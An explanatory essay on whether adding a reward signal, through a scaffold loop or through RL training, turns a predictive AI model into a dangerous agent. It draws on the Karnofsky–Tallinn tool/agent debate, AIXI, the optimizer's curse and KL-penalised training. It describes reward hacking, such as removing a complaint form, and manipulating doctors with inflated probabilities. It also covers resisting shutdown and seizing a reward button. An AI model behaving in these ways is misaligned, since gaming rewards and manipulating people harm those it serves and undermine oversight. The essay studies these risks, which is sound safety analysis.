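# Whether attaching a reward signal for real-world actions makes a purely computing AI model dangerous

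## The argument and the concepts it uses

Writers on AI safety often distinguish systems that only compute from systems that act. A system that only computes takes in data and returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. A system that acts changes something in the world without waiting for a person to decide. A reward signal is a number, computed from what happened after an action, that is used to choose further actions or to train the system. According to one well-known argument, giving a powerful computing system such a number to increase is a small addition that makes it an agent, and a capable enough agent could threaten humanity's survival.

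Developers have already added a reward signal to many leading AI systems. A language model is first trained to predict text, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes training by reward as part of how developers make most state-of-the-art systems.

Three examples clarify the terms. A pocket calculator shows 4 when someone keys in 2 + 2. A drug-forecasting model takes a patient's record and the name of a drug, and returns the probability that the patient recovers within a week. A drug-ordering program uses that same model to compare every drug in the hospital's stock, then sends an order for the best one to the pharmacy with no doctor in between. The ordering program contains no medical knowledge beyond what is in the forecasting model, and differs from it by only a few lines of ordinary code.

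### The agent loop

AI textbooks use the word "agent" very broadly. Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *Agents and Environments*, a chapter in another textbook, counts a worm, a lamp and a corporation as agents. Russell and Norvig concede that even a calculator could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display a particular answer, but they add that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. For the present question, it is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a system that selects actions by their expected effects and carries them out.

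Such a system repeats five steps. It observes its surroundings, builds or updates a model of how they work, predicts what each available action would lead to, chooses an action by ranking the predictions, and acts. The next round begins when it observes the result.

| Step | Calculator | Drug-forecasting model | Drug-ordering program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Keystrokes only | Only the record that a person enters | Yes, including the results of earlier orders |
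| Model | No | Yes, learned from past cases | Yes, by calling the forecasting model |
| Forecast | No | Yes, for the drug that a person names | Yes, for every drug in stock |
| Choose | No | No | Yes, by the highest forecast |
| Act | No, it only shows a result | No, it only shows a probability | Yes, it sends the order |

The forecasting model already does the steps that require medical knowledge. The missing steps, choosing and acting, are easy to add. Choosing requires finding the largest number in a list, and acting requires a connection to the pharmacy.

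The calculator and the forecasting model both display something on a screen, which Russell and Norvig count as an action when software does it. Whether the output is an action in the sense that matters here depends on how it was produced. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honest prediction of what actions lead to from prediction made in order to influence outcomes. If the model returns 70 per cent because that figure fits the past cases, it has only predicted, even if a doctor then prescribes the drug. The same 70 per cent would be an action if some process had picked it for its effect on the doctor. The essay *AI: requirements for pernicious policies* gives the extreme example of a calculator, which could in theory display a series of messages that manipulated people into catastrophe. However, nothing in a calculator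 searches for such messages, tests them or selects them.

Agency also comes in degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) avoids drawing a sharp boundary and lists four characteristics that increase agency: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world without a person in between, how far it behaves as if built for a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. The drug-ordering program scores high on directness and on having a measurable objective. It scores low on the other two, because someone fixed its list of drugs in advance and it looks only a week ahead. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, add the range of available actions, or affordances. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent and still have none. The ordering program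 is therefore an agent, but a weak one. A hospital might have good reason to distrust it without anyone fearing human extinction, so getting from "agent" to "existential danger" takes a separate argument.

### Loss, reward and return

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. The drug-forecasting model takes a record and a drug and returns a probability. It is a *predictive model* in the strict sense because training scores it only on accuracy.

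Prediction loss measures how badly a forecast fitted what happened. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a patient who recovered, the loss is 0.22 if the model had assigned recovery a probability of 0.8, and 1.20 if it had assigned 0.3. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many past cases.

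The remaining terms concern acting:

- An action is anything a system does that can change its surroundings, such as ordering 50 milligrams of a drug.
- A policy is the rule, or probability distribution, by which a system picks an action in each situation. "Order the drug with the highest forecast" is a policy, and so is "order drug A nine times in ten and drug B otherwise".
- A reward is the number computed from what followed the action: 1 if the patient recovers within the week, say, and 0 if not.
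- The return is the total of rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted. For a patient under treatment for months, it adds up the good weeks.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more probable. If patients recover more often on drug A, the policy shifts towards drug A.
- Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the hospital computes the reward from discharge papers, and the program can sign them, it can score 1 for every patient by sending them all home.

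The return has a standard formula:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35 as much as an immediate one, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 0.90 as much. The closer γ is to 1, the more a policy can accept poor results now for better ones much later and still earn a high return. Such long-term plans matter a good deal to the argument about danger.

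In reinforcement learning, the learner does not know at first how its actions affect rewards and finds out by observing. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an early example from medicine, Thompson's version of the problem, in which an action was choosing a treatment and a reward was a cured patient.

Reward hacking doesn't require much intelligence. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner whose score is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximise the score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again.

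Prediction loss and reward can rate the same event in opposite ways. Suppose the forecasting model gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of recovery on some drug, and the patient takes the drug and does not recover. The loss is 0.11, which is very good for a forecaster, but the reward is 0, the worst possible for an agent. The reward depends only on whether patients recover, so it favours more recoveries over fewer, which the loss on that past case does not.

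Designers have good reason to want a reward of this kind. Russell and Norvig advise them to score what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. In their vacuum cleaner example, a point for each clean square works better than a point for each load of dirt. This is standard good practice in building agents, but the safety proposal that Bengio and colleagues made in 2026 excludes it for their predictor, because it rules out any training reward that induces a preference for future states of the world.

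### Where the argument came from

An early explicit version of the argument appears in a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was looking into the Singularity Institute, which warned of disaster from advanced AI. He asked Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions should not simply report them. Karnofsky compared such a machine to computers doing arithmetic, which surpassed people almost immediately once people knew how to make them add, without rewriting their own code or acquiring resources.

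Tallinn granted that a powerful system of this kind was conceivable but called it inherently unstable, because someone need only connect it to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. For example, the program could repeatedly ask the predictor which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the car to it, which he thought would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He worried more about a human using the predictor to gain control of the world. His confidence that people would not be tempted looks less justified now, since the leading AI companies are deliberately building general-purpose agents, as Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025.

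The exchange led to a public essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which set out the distinction between "tool" and "agent" that later writers took up. Its example of a tool is again Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best, and lets the user change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no single quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone. On his account, a tool and an agent can run the same calculation and differ only in whether the last instruction is to display the best action or execute it.

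In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern later described tools as "AIs limited to pure computation", meaning functions from data to an output such as a probability. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete them. Below, "Tool AI" means AI that gives information or advice and leaves every action to people.

### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument needs five premises. Each stands here with the section or sections that test it.

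1. A system that only computes has no aims. (*Whether a model trained without reward is safe*.)
2. A reward over actions supplies the steps of the agent loop that the system lacks. (*Attaching a reward at run time* and *Attaching a reward in training*.)
3. The resulting system pursues the reward. (*Attaching a reward in training*, *Whether staying close to the base model limits the danger* and *What happened when language models were rewarded for acting*.)
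4. A capable enough pursuer of reward seeks control over its surroundings, people included, because control helps to secure the reward. (*When pursuit of reward would become an existential danger*.)
5. Someone will build such a system. (*Whether developers would leave the reward out*.)

The premise about aims is safe to assume for a calculator but less so for a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model which learns to imitate human writing may plausibly imitate human drives too. If they are right, the argument's first step fails, but the danger does not shrink; some of it would exist before anyone attached a reward.

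The premise about missing steps combines two additions. One is a reward, which gives a basis for choosing among forecasts, and the other is a connection through which the chosen action takes effect. The conversion needs both. A program that scores every drug and prints the ranking for a doctor has a reward function, but it is still a tool because it doesn't send anything to the pharmacy.

An argument that the system pursues its reward risks assuming this in its definition of reward. Chan and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on RL, in which rewards are numbers that the agent "seeks to maximize over time". That describes the problem an RL algorithm is designed to solve. Experiments have to determine whether a particular trained system seeks the number or has only picked up habits that used to raise it.

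Versions of the claim about control differ greatly in strength. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, holds that agents much more intelligent than people would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over people if the agents' objectives were problematic. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* makes a stronger claim. It cites six assumptions said to imply that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. A reader can accept that the reward signal turns a tool into an agent and still reject both claims. The drug-ordering program, with its one-week horizon, gives some reason to treat the question of agency separately from the question of control.

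### Two ways to attach a reward

Developers can attach a reward when they run a model or when they train it. Attaching it at run time leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model is placed in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that feeds it inputs and turns its outputs into actions. The scaffold gets a forecast from the model for each possible action, scores the forecasts and carries out the action with the best score. The drug-ordering program works this way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could do the same with their proposed non-agentic system, by asking it what one should do to achieve a goal and continuing to feed it the observations that follow from each action. They treated this as misuse to guard against. More recently, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a predictor trained without RL could be used to build an agent with safety guarantees. Both sides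 of the old dispute therefore accept that a predictor can become the core of an agent, but they disagree about whether the result is safe.

In training, the developer lets the model act, computes the reward, and adjusts the model's weights so that highly rewarded actions become more probable. The model then selects actions using these weights, which no programmer wrote.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to undo the conversion. If the scaffold is removed, the drug-forecasting model returns the same probabilities as before, but removing the reward function after RL leaves the altered weights in place. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent trained in this way keeps trying to maximise the rewards its training led it to expect, even if none arrive. An auditor can also read a scaffold's goal in its code, whereas researchers have to infer an RL-trained model's goal,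 if it has one, from its behaviour or internal workings.

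## Attaching a reward at run time: choosing actions by the model's forecasts

A programmer who has a forecasting model and wants an agent can leave the model as it is and write a loop around it. Each round has four steps:

1. List the candidate actions.
2. Ask the model what each action would lead to.
3. Compute the reward that each forecast outcome would earn.
4. Carry out the action with the highest reward.

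The program then observes the result, adds it to its data and starts again. Many models return probabilities for several outcomes instead of a single forecast. In that case the program multiplies each outcome's reward by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total:

chosen action = the *a* with the highest value of Σ *P*(*o* | *d*, *a*) × *R*(*o*)

Here *d* is the data so far, *o* is a possible outcome, *P* is the model's forecast and *R* is the reward, which the programmer writes.

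Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a program of this kind in 2011. Karnofsky sketched a few lines of code that go through all possible actions, call a prediction function for each, score the predicted outcome by what the user asked for, and keep the leader. The last line reports the leading action to the user. A year later Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two lists of instructions:

| | Tool | Agent |
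|---|---|---|
| First instruction | Calculate which action would maximise a parameter, given the existing data | The same |
| Second instruction | Summarise the calculation for the user, including likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions | Execute the action |

Karnofsky found this reassuring. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose the tool's second instruction. But they can just as easily swap in an instruction to act, which was Tallinn's worry. When Tallinn asked whether adding a main loop to such a tool would be "rather trivial", Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely". He doubted that a loop which could only send packets of data would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. This doubt concerns how much the program's actions could achieve and doesn't address how it chooses them.

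The second instruction matters because a person who reads the summary can reject the top-scoring action. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans that score well on that goal, which are to kill all humans or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person would reject the first plan immediately, but if a program executes the top-scoring plan automatically, no one has a chance to reject it.

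### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants fewer complaints, so it sets the reward at 1 − (complaints per week / 100). The program can take three actions, and the model forecasts how many complaints per week would follow each one.

| Action | Forecast complaints per week | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault in the product | 40 | 0.6 |
| Apologise to customers | 60 | 0.4 |
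| Remove the complaint form | 0 | 1.0 |

The program removes the form. This is reward hacking, even though the model correctly forecast that doing so would bring complaints down to zero. The model might also have correctly forecast how many customers would still own a faulty product, but the program never requests that forecast because the reward depends only on complaints.

A more accurate model would not help here, because it would also forecast zero. A better reward might help. If the company subtracted from the reward for every faulty product still in use, the program would fix the fault, at least until it could alter that count too.

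The program is also limited to the actions on its list. If people write a short list, the worst the program can do is the worst action on it, and a cautious programmer would have deleted the third line. Much of that protection disappears when a language model proposes the candidate actions, because nobody has read the list in advance.

### The same loop with a calculator

If a pocket calculator replaced the model, it could not take the loop's question about what fixing the fault would lead to as input. Its display, say a 0, would be the same for all three actions. All three would then get the same reward, and the program would pick the first on the list or one at random. Changing the reward formula wouldn't help, because any formula gives every action the same reward when the forecasts are identical.

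The program would choose to fix the fault if a person gave the calculator a formula for complaints, such as 100 − 60 × (faults fixed). But the knowledge of how repairs affect complaints would be in the formula, which is a small model that the person wrote, and the calculator would only do the arithmetic.

A reward attached at run time therefore makes the system choose actions using whatever the model can already forecast about their effects, but it adds no knowledge. The calculator is a poor guide to what would happen with a stronger model, because a calculator lacks both aims and forecasts, and a reward can supply only the aims.

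Even a model that predicts very well can be a bad core for an agent if its forecasts are of the wrong kind. Suppose doctors in the hospital give drug B mainly to their sickest patients. The drug-forecasting model correctly learns from the records that patients on drug B recover less often, so the ordering program avoids drug B even if it is the better drug. To choose well, the program needs to know what would happen if it ordered the drug, but the records only show what happened when doctors ordered it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that watching others act can be causally insufficient for learning to make decisions.

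### AIXI, the limiting case

If better forecasts make a better agent, the limiting case is a loop with the best possible predictor and unlimited time to search. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described this case with a mathematical model called AIXI. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of predicting sequences from an unknown source with decision theory, which specifies what an agent should do once it knows the probabilities.

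AIXI acts in cycles numbered 1 to *m*. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into one line, which splits into a predictor and a search. The predictor gives a weight *w* to every possible course of events:

*w* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over all programs *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

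*U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. A program is included only if, given AIXI's actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question, so every program that contradicts the past is excluded. Shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

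The search then picks the action for the current cycle *k*:

*a*ₖ = argmax(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × *w*

The brackets hold the total reward from now to the end. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each max takes the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI receives the result of one action before choosing the next. So AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over every computable world that fits its experience, assuming it keeps choosing this way.

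AIXI runs the full four-step loop, but it receives its reward from outside, along with its observations, whereas the complaints program calculates its reward from a formula in the code. AIXI therefore also forecasts whatever produces the reward, including the people who send it. Writers disagree about how much follows from this. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wrote that Hutter had come to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Hutter's own 2012 overview lists manipulating or threatening a teacher for more reward among AIXI's possible behaviours, but calls many such questions "essentially unexplored". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AIXI would "arguably" seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave.

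Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate the sum over all programs. Hutter's version from 2000, which limits time to *t* and program length to *l*, needs computing time on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. With a length limit of 100 bits, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰. Rough approximations can run, and Hutter reported in 2012 that one had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

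Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, describe training a very large model to predict internet text as a limited approximation of the universal predictor. Following AIXI's recipe would then mean adding planning and decision-making code on top. They consider it an open question how closely today's scaffolds follow that recipe. They add that most of AIXI's work could in principle move from the search into the predictor. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) develops a variant along these lines, which has no explicit model of the environment and works instead with the total reward over a fixed number of future steps.

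AIXI supports the premise that a predictor, a reward and a search are enough to make an agent, and in theory an extremely capable one. It is much weaker evidence about programs that someone could actually run, because it assumes away the two problems that such programs face.

### The cost of search and the pull of overestimates

Choosing is easy when the candidates are three actions or the drugs a hospital stocks, but hard when each candidate is a plan with many steps. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a program that checked a million per second would need about three million years to check them all.

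Perfect forecasts do not by themselves yield good plans, a problem Yudkowsky raised against Karnofsky's code, which goes through all possible actions. Google Maps does not check every route. A designer would use a search method that ignores most of them, and the faster methods only guarantee a route within some factor of the best. His other example is Rubik's Cube, where anyone can calculate exactly what a series of turns will do. By his account, mathematicians and programmers still took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough for any position, and even then they could not compute the shortest solution for every cube.

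This limits what a "trivial" master program can do. A few lines of code around a good predictor will find good single actions, but finding a long and clever plan requires a clever search method. The most likely source of that method is the model itself, if it has learned from human writing which plans are worth considering. Search also makes the program harder to audit. A plan found through a shortcut depends on the shortcut as well as the reward, so an auditor can no longer predict what the program will do from the reward function alone.

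The other problem gets worse as the search gets better. Forecasts contain errors, and a program that picks the highest forecast tends to pick one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for people who rank alternatives by estimated value. In its simplest example, which the online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high.

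The gap grows with the number of options. The best of 100 such forecasts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected maximum of *n* normal draws as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Their formula comes within 0.03 of both figures. In the complaints example, suppose that 10,000 actions would all lead to 50 complaints a week, and that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5. The program will choose an action with a forecast of about 31 complaints, but that action will lead to 50.

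The expected disappointment is largest when the options' true values are equal. It shrinks as those values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest forecast. Smith and Winkler also proposed adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods before comparing them. In the simplest version, the program moves every forecast towards the average for actions of that kind, and gives the average more weight when the forecast is less reliable.

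If all forecasts are equally reliable, this adjustment lowers the reward the program expects but doesn't change how it ranks the actions, so it makes the same choice. The adjustment changes the choice when some forecasts are less reliable than others, which is the more dangerous case. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 actions are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 100 are unlike anything in the training data, with errors of standard deviation 3. The highest forecast among the unfamiliar actions will be about 7.5 too high, compared with about 3.9 among the familiar ones. Without an adjustment, the program will nearly always choose an unfamiliar action.

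Running the loop repeatedly corrects some of these errors. If the model's forecast for an action is too optimistic, the system tries the action, the result is worse than forecast, and the next forecast is lower, assuming that the first attempt did no lasting damage. But the system never tries an action that looked too bad, so that error stays. Even AIXI can fail in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a starting belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, and AIXI with that belief may never learn to act optimally.

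Overestimation mostly makes an agent incompetent, and better models would reduce it. In the complaint form example, however, the forecast is right but the reward is wrong, and an agent with a better model finds such actions more reliably.

### Whether effective plans are dangerous without an agent

So far the danger has come from a loop that someone wrote on purpose. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by the pseudonymous Veedrac, argues that a good enough answer to an innocent question can be dangerous even if no person writes a loop. In its example, a text-predicting model is more intuitive than any person, but it has no wants, keeps no memory between runs, and can do at most about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for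 a better way, the model responds with a short script that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

In the essay's main story, the user reads the script without running it. In the other version, the user runs it, and the script's programs start more programs, learn to coordinate, and grow into a system that pursues paperclips without limit. Veedrac stresses that the model had no hidden motive for writing the script. Training had made it good at producing answers that work, and an agent is a very effective way to get things done. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help, because it could suggest calling another model. Restricting it to advice might not help either, if the best advice for a paperclip factory is a technology that could kill everyone. On this view, the intelligence can stay in the model, and the agent can be "a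 bunch of janky generated scripts loosely tied together".

The argument is right that a search can find a bad outcome without anyone wanting it, as the complaint form shows. It is less convincing about how a text predictor would come to give such powerful answers. Training on text rewards the likely continuation, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is the name of a shop. Even by the essay's own account, nothing ever optimised the model to give answers so much better than those it was trained on, and the script might crash. The script would have failed as written, because the model had to invent the command for calling itself.

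Another reply in the debate over Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is that even with powerful forecasts, a single plan is much less worrying than a closed loop with the environment. A capable agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring about a result even when people try to prevent it, and changes its actions if they respond differently. A predictor's answer depends on what is true and doesn't change to get around whoever reads it.

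In the complaints example, suppose a manager asks for one plan and removes the form herself. Customers start sending emails instead, so the plan has failed, and nothing more happens until she asks again. A looping program whose reward counts emails would detect them in its next round, find that a filter reduces the count to zero, and install it. Veedrac's story supports the reply on this point. The user finds it easy not to run the script, and Veedrac acknowledges that it would not have been easy if an intelligent agent had been working to get the script run.

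But the reply holds only under certain conditions. If people carry out every plan without reading it, for instance by copying the model's code straight into a robot, they become the last step of the loop. People may also be unable to check a plan. Yudkowsky's example is a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein to cure cancer, where people could not verify how the protein would fold. It also matters what people ask the model. The answer to "What would happen if we did this?" depends only on the facts, whereas the answer to "What plan would work best?" is a plan selected for its effects, possibly including its effects on people who would object.

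The most serious difficulty is that a single plan can contain a loop. The paperclip script is a single answer, but running it once starts a program that observes, chooses and acts by itself. Asking for a plan is safer than running a loop when people understand the plan and the plan leaves later decisions to them.

### Whether the agent is the model or the whole program

An agent has to both select actions and carry them out, so in all these examples the agent is the whole program. The loop selects and carries out the actions, but it has no basis for choosing between them without the forecasts, which are all the model provides.

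An inspector could test the complaints model for years and find only honest, accurate forecasts, and the program built on it would still remove the form. A certificate that a model has no aims is therefore weak evidence of how a product containing it will behave.

The model does not resist the program being switched off, since its forecasts are the same whether or not anyone uses them. The program as a whole might resist if its list included actions that keep it running and the model correctly forecast that a stopped program earns no more reward. This resistance would come from forecasting accurately and adding up the forecast rewards, without any fear of shutdown in the system.

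On the other hand, the division into parts gives people considerable control. Besides reading the reward or deleting the loop, they can shorten the list of actions, log each forecast next to what happened, or require a signature before the fourth step. This control depends on Karnofsky's condition that the calculation is a distinct step which programmers can separate from the rest. He thought intelligence probably involves separate steps for considering and scoring actions, though he was not highly confident. In many language-model agents the separation is already partial, because the same model proposes the actions, predicts their results and picks one in a single stretch of text. When more of the choosing happens inside the model, people have less in the scaffold to inspect or remove.

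## Attaching a reward in training: how the model itself changes

The other way to attach a reward is in training, where it changes the model's weights. The rule for training an actor determines how the reward changes them, and it is easiest to understand when compared with the rule for training a predictor.

### Two training rules

Both rules change the weights in many small steps. For a predictor scored by logarithmic loss, one step is:

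θ ← θ + η × ∇ ln *p*(*y* | *x*, θ)

For an actor, the simplest rule is called REINFORCE, and it belongs to a family of methods called policy gradients:

θ ← θ + η × *R* × ∇ ln π(*a* | *x*, θ)

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for all the model's weights, and the arrow means "replace with".
- *x* is the input, such as a patient's record or the start of a sentence.
- *y* is what actually followed *x* in the training data, such as the next word that a person wrote.
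- *a* is an action that the model itself has just picked.
- *p* and π are the probabilities that the model, with its current weights, gives to *y* and *a*.
- ∇, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
- *R* is the reward that followed *a*.

The predictor's rule makes whatever the data contains more probable, regardless of what the model's own output led to. The actor's rule makes the model's own choice more probable by an amount that depends on *R*, and therefore on what that choice caused.

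REINFORCE follows from the aim of raising the expected reward, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write as an average over everything the model might output. With a finite number of actions, it is Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*). Its gradient is Σ *R*(*a*) ∇π(*a*), which equals Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*) ∇ ln π(*a*) because ∇ ln π is ∇π divided by π. This is also an average over the model's own actions, so a developer can estimate it by letting the model act many times and averaging *R*(*a*) ∇ ln π(*a*), without knowing why an action earned its reward.

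Suppose a language model handles the complaints from the earlier example. Before training by reward, it fixes the fault with probability 0.70, apologises with probability 0.29 and removes the complaint form with probability 0.01. The rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0 as before, so the average reward is 0.546. If the model's only weights were one score per action, the average step would change each score in proportion to the action's probability times its reward minus the average reward. The changes are +0.038 for fixing, −0.042 for apologising and +0.005 for removing the form.

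Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to fix the fault. The probability of removing the form falls slightly, because the model seldom tries it and the score for fixing rises faster. If training continues long enough and the model keeps trying all three actions, removal eventually becomes the most likely action, since it has the highest reward. A developer who checked only the early results would have seen a model getting better at its job.

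### The calculator and the forecasting model

A pocket calculator has no adjustable weights, so training has nothing to change, and the calculator will show 4 for 2 + 2 whatever the size of the reward. It also gives the same answer every time, so even if someone added weights, the reward couldn't favor better attempts over worse ones until the answers varied.

The drug-forecasting model does have weights. Suppose the hospital stops scoring it on accuracy and instead gives it a reward of 1 whenever a patient recovers, while letting the displayed probability vary a little from patient to patient. Drug B is the best drug available and works in 60 per cent of cases, but doctors hesitate to prescribe any drug when the screen shows less than 80 per cent. More patients will recover after the screen shows 85 per cent than after it shows the accurate 60, so training makes the model more likely to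 display 85.

The display still looks the same, but the number it shows now depends on how that number will affect the doctor. The model has no direct connection to the pharmacy, but the doctor links the two. This form of conversion is more troubling than the ordering program because someone reading the hospital's code would find only a model that shows probabilities.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

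If developers maximise only expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. A language model would then produce the same text over and over. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective does not reward variety.

The common remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the base model. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

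*D*(π, π₀) = Σ π(*a*) ln [π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)]

Here π₀ is the base model and π the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when the trained model often does something that the base model hardly ever did. The penalised objective is:

*J* = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) − β *D*(π, π₀)

The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given departure. To find the best policy, first combine the two sums:

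*J* = −β Σ π(*a*) ln [π(*a*) / (π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β))]

Now define a new distribution, π\*, in which *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

Substituting π\* gives *J* = β ln *Z* − β *D*(π, π\*). Training cannot change *Z*, and the divergence *D* is never negative, so *J* is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β).

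| Action | Base probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 70% | 0.6 | 54% | 2% |
| Apologise | 29% | 0.4 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Remove the form | 1% | 1.0 | 42% | 98% |

At β = 0.1, the expected reward rises from 0.546 to about 0.764, and the penalty offsets about 0.139 of that gain. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears inside an exponential. The reward multiplies the probability of removing the form, relative to that of fixing the fault, by about 55 at β = 0.1 and by about 3,000 at β = 0.05. Removal becomes the most probable action once β falls below about 0.094. *Whether staying close to the base model limits the danger* examines how far developers can rely on the penalty.

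Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The base model is the prior, the factor exp(*r*/β) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards turns the factors into probabilities without changing the result. At β = 0.1, removing the form would be certain to count as "good", fixing the fault would have a 1.8 per cent chance, and apologising a 0.25 per cent chance. The update is equivalent to learning that the chosen action was good, and it raises the probability of removal from 1 to 42 per cent.

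They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that pure reward maximisation ruins a language model, while methods that only reduce a divergence work well, so the good results probably come from reducing the divergence. They also admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as why the expected reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

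On this interpretation, a trained model is more like a base model that has received some information than a relentless maximiser. But the probabilities are the same under either description, and the company's model still removes the form 42 times in 100. The reward determines what counts as good, and the Bayesian interpretation doesn't correct a bad reward.

### From answers to actions

Korbak and colleagues treat a whole text as one choice with one score, which suits a model that answers a question and stops. An agent makes many choices and receives new information between them. The policy gradient then becomes:

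θ ← θ + η × *G* × Σ ∇ ln π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, θ)

*G* is the return, *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is everything the model has done and observed up to that point. The environment's behaviour affects *G* and *h*ₜ, but the formula has no term for it because it doesn't depend on the weights. Developers can therefore train an agent in an environment that neither they nor the model can describe mathematically.

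In the simplest version of this training, every step in an attempt gets the same credit. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file at step 5, repairs a bug at step 20 and passes the tests at step 40. The reward makes both the deletion and the repair more likely, even though the deletion contributed nothing. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful steps from the accidental ones, and this takes longer when the reward comes late or rarely.

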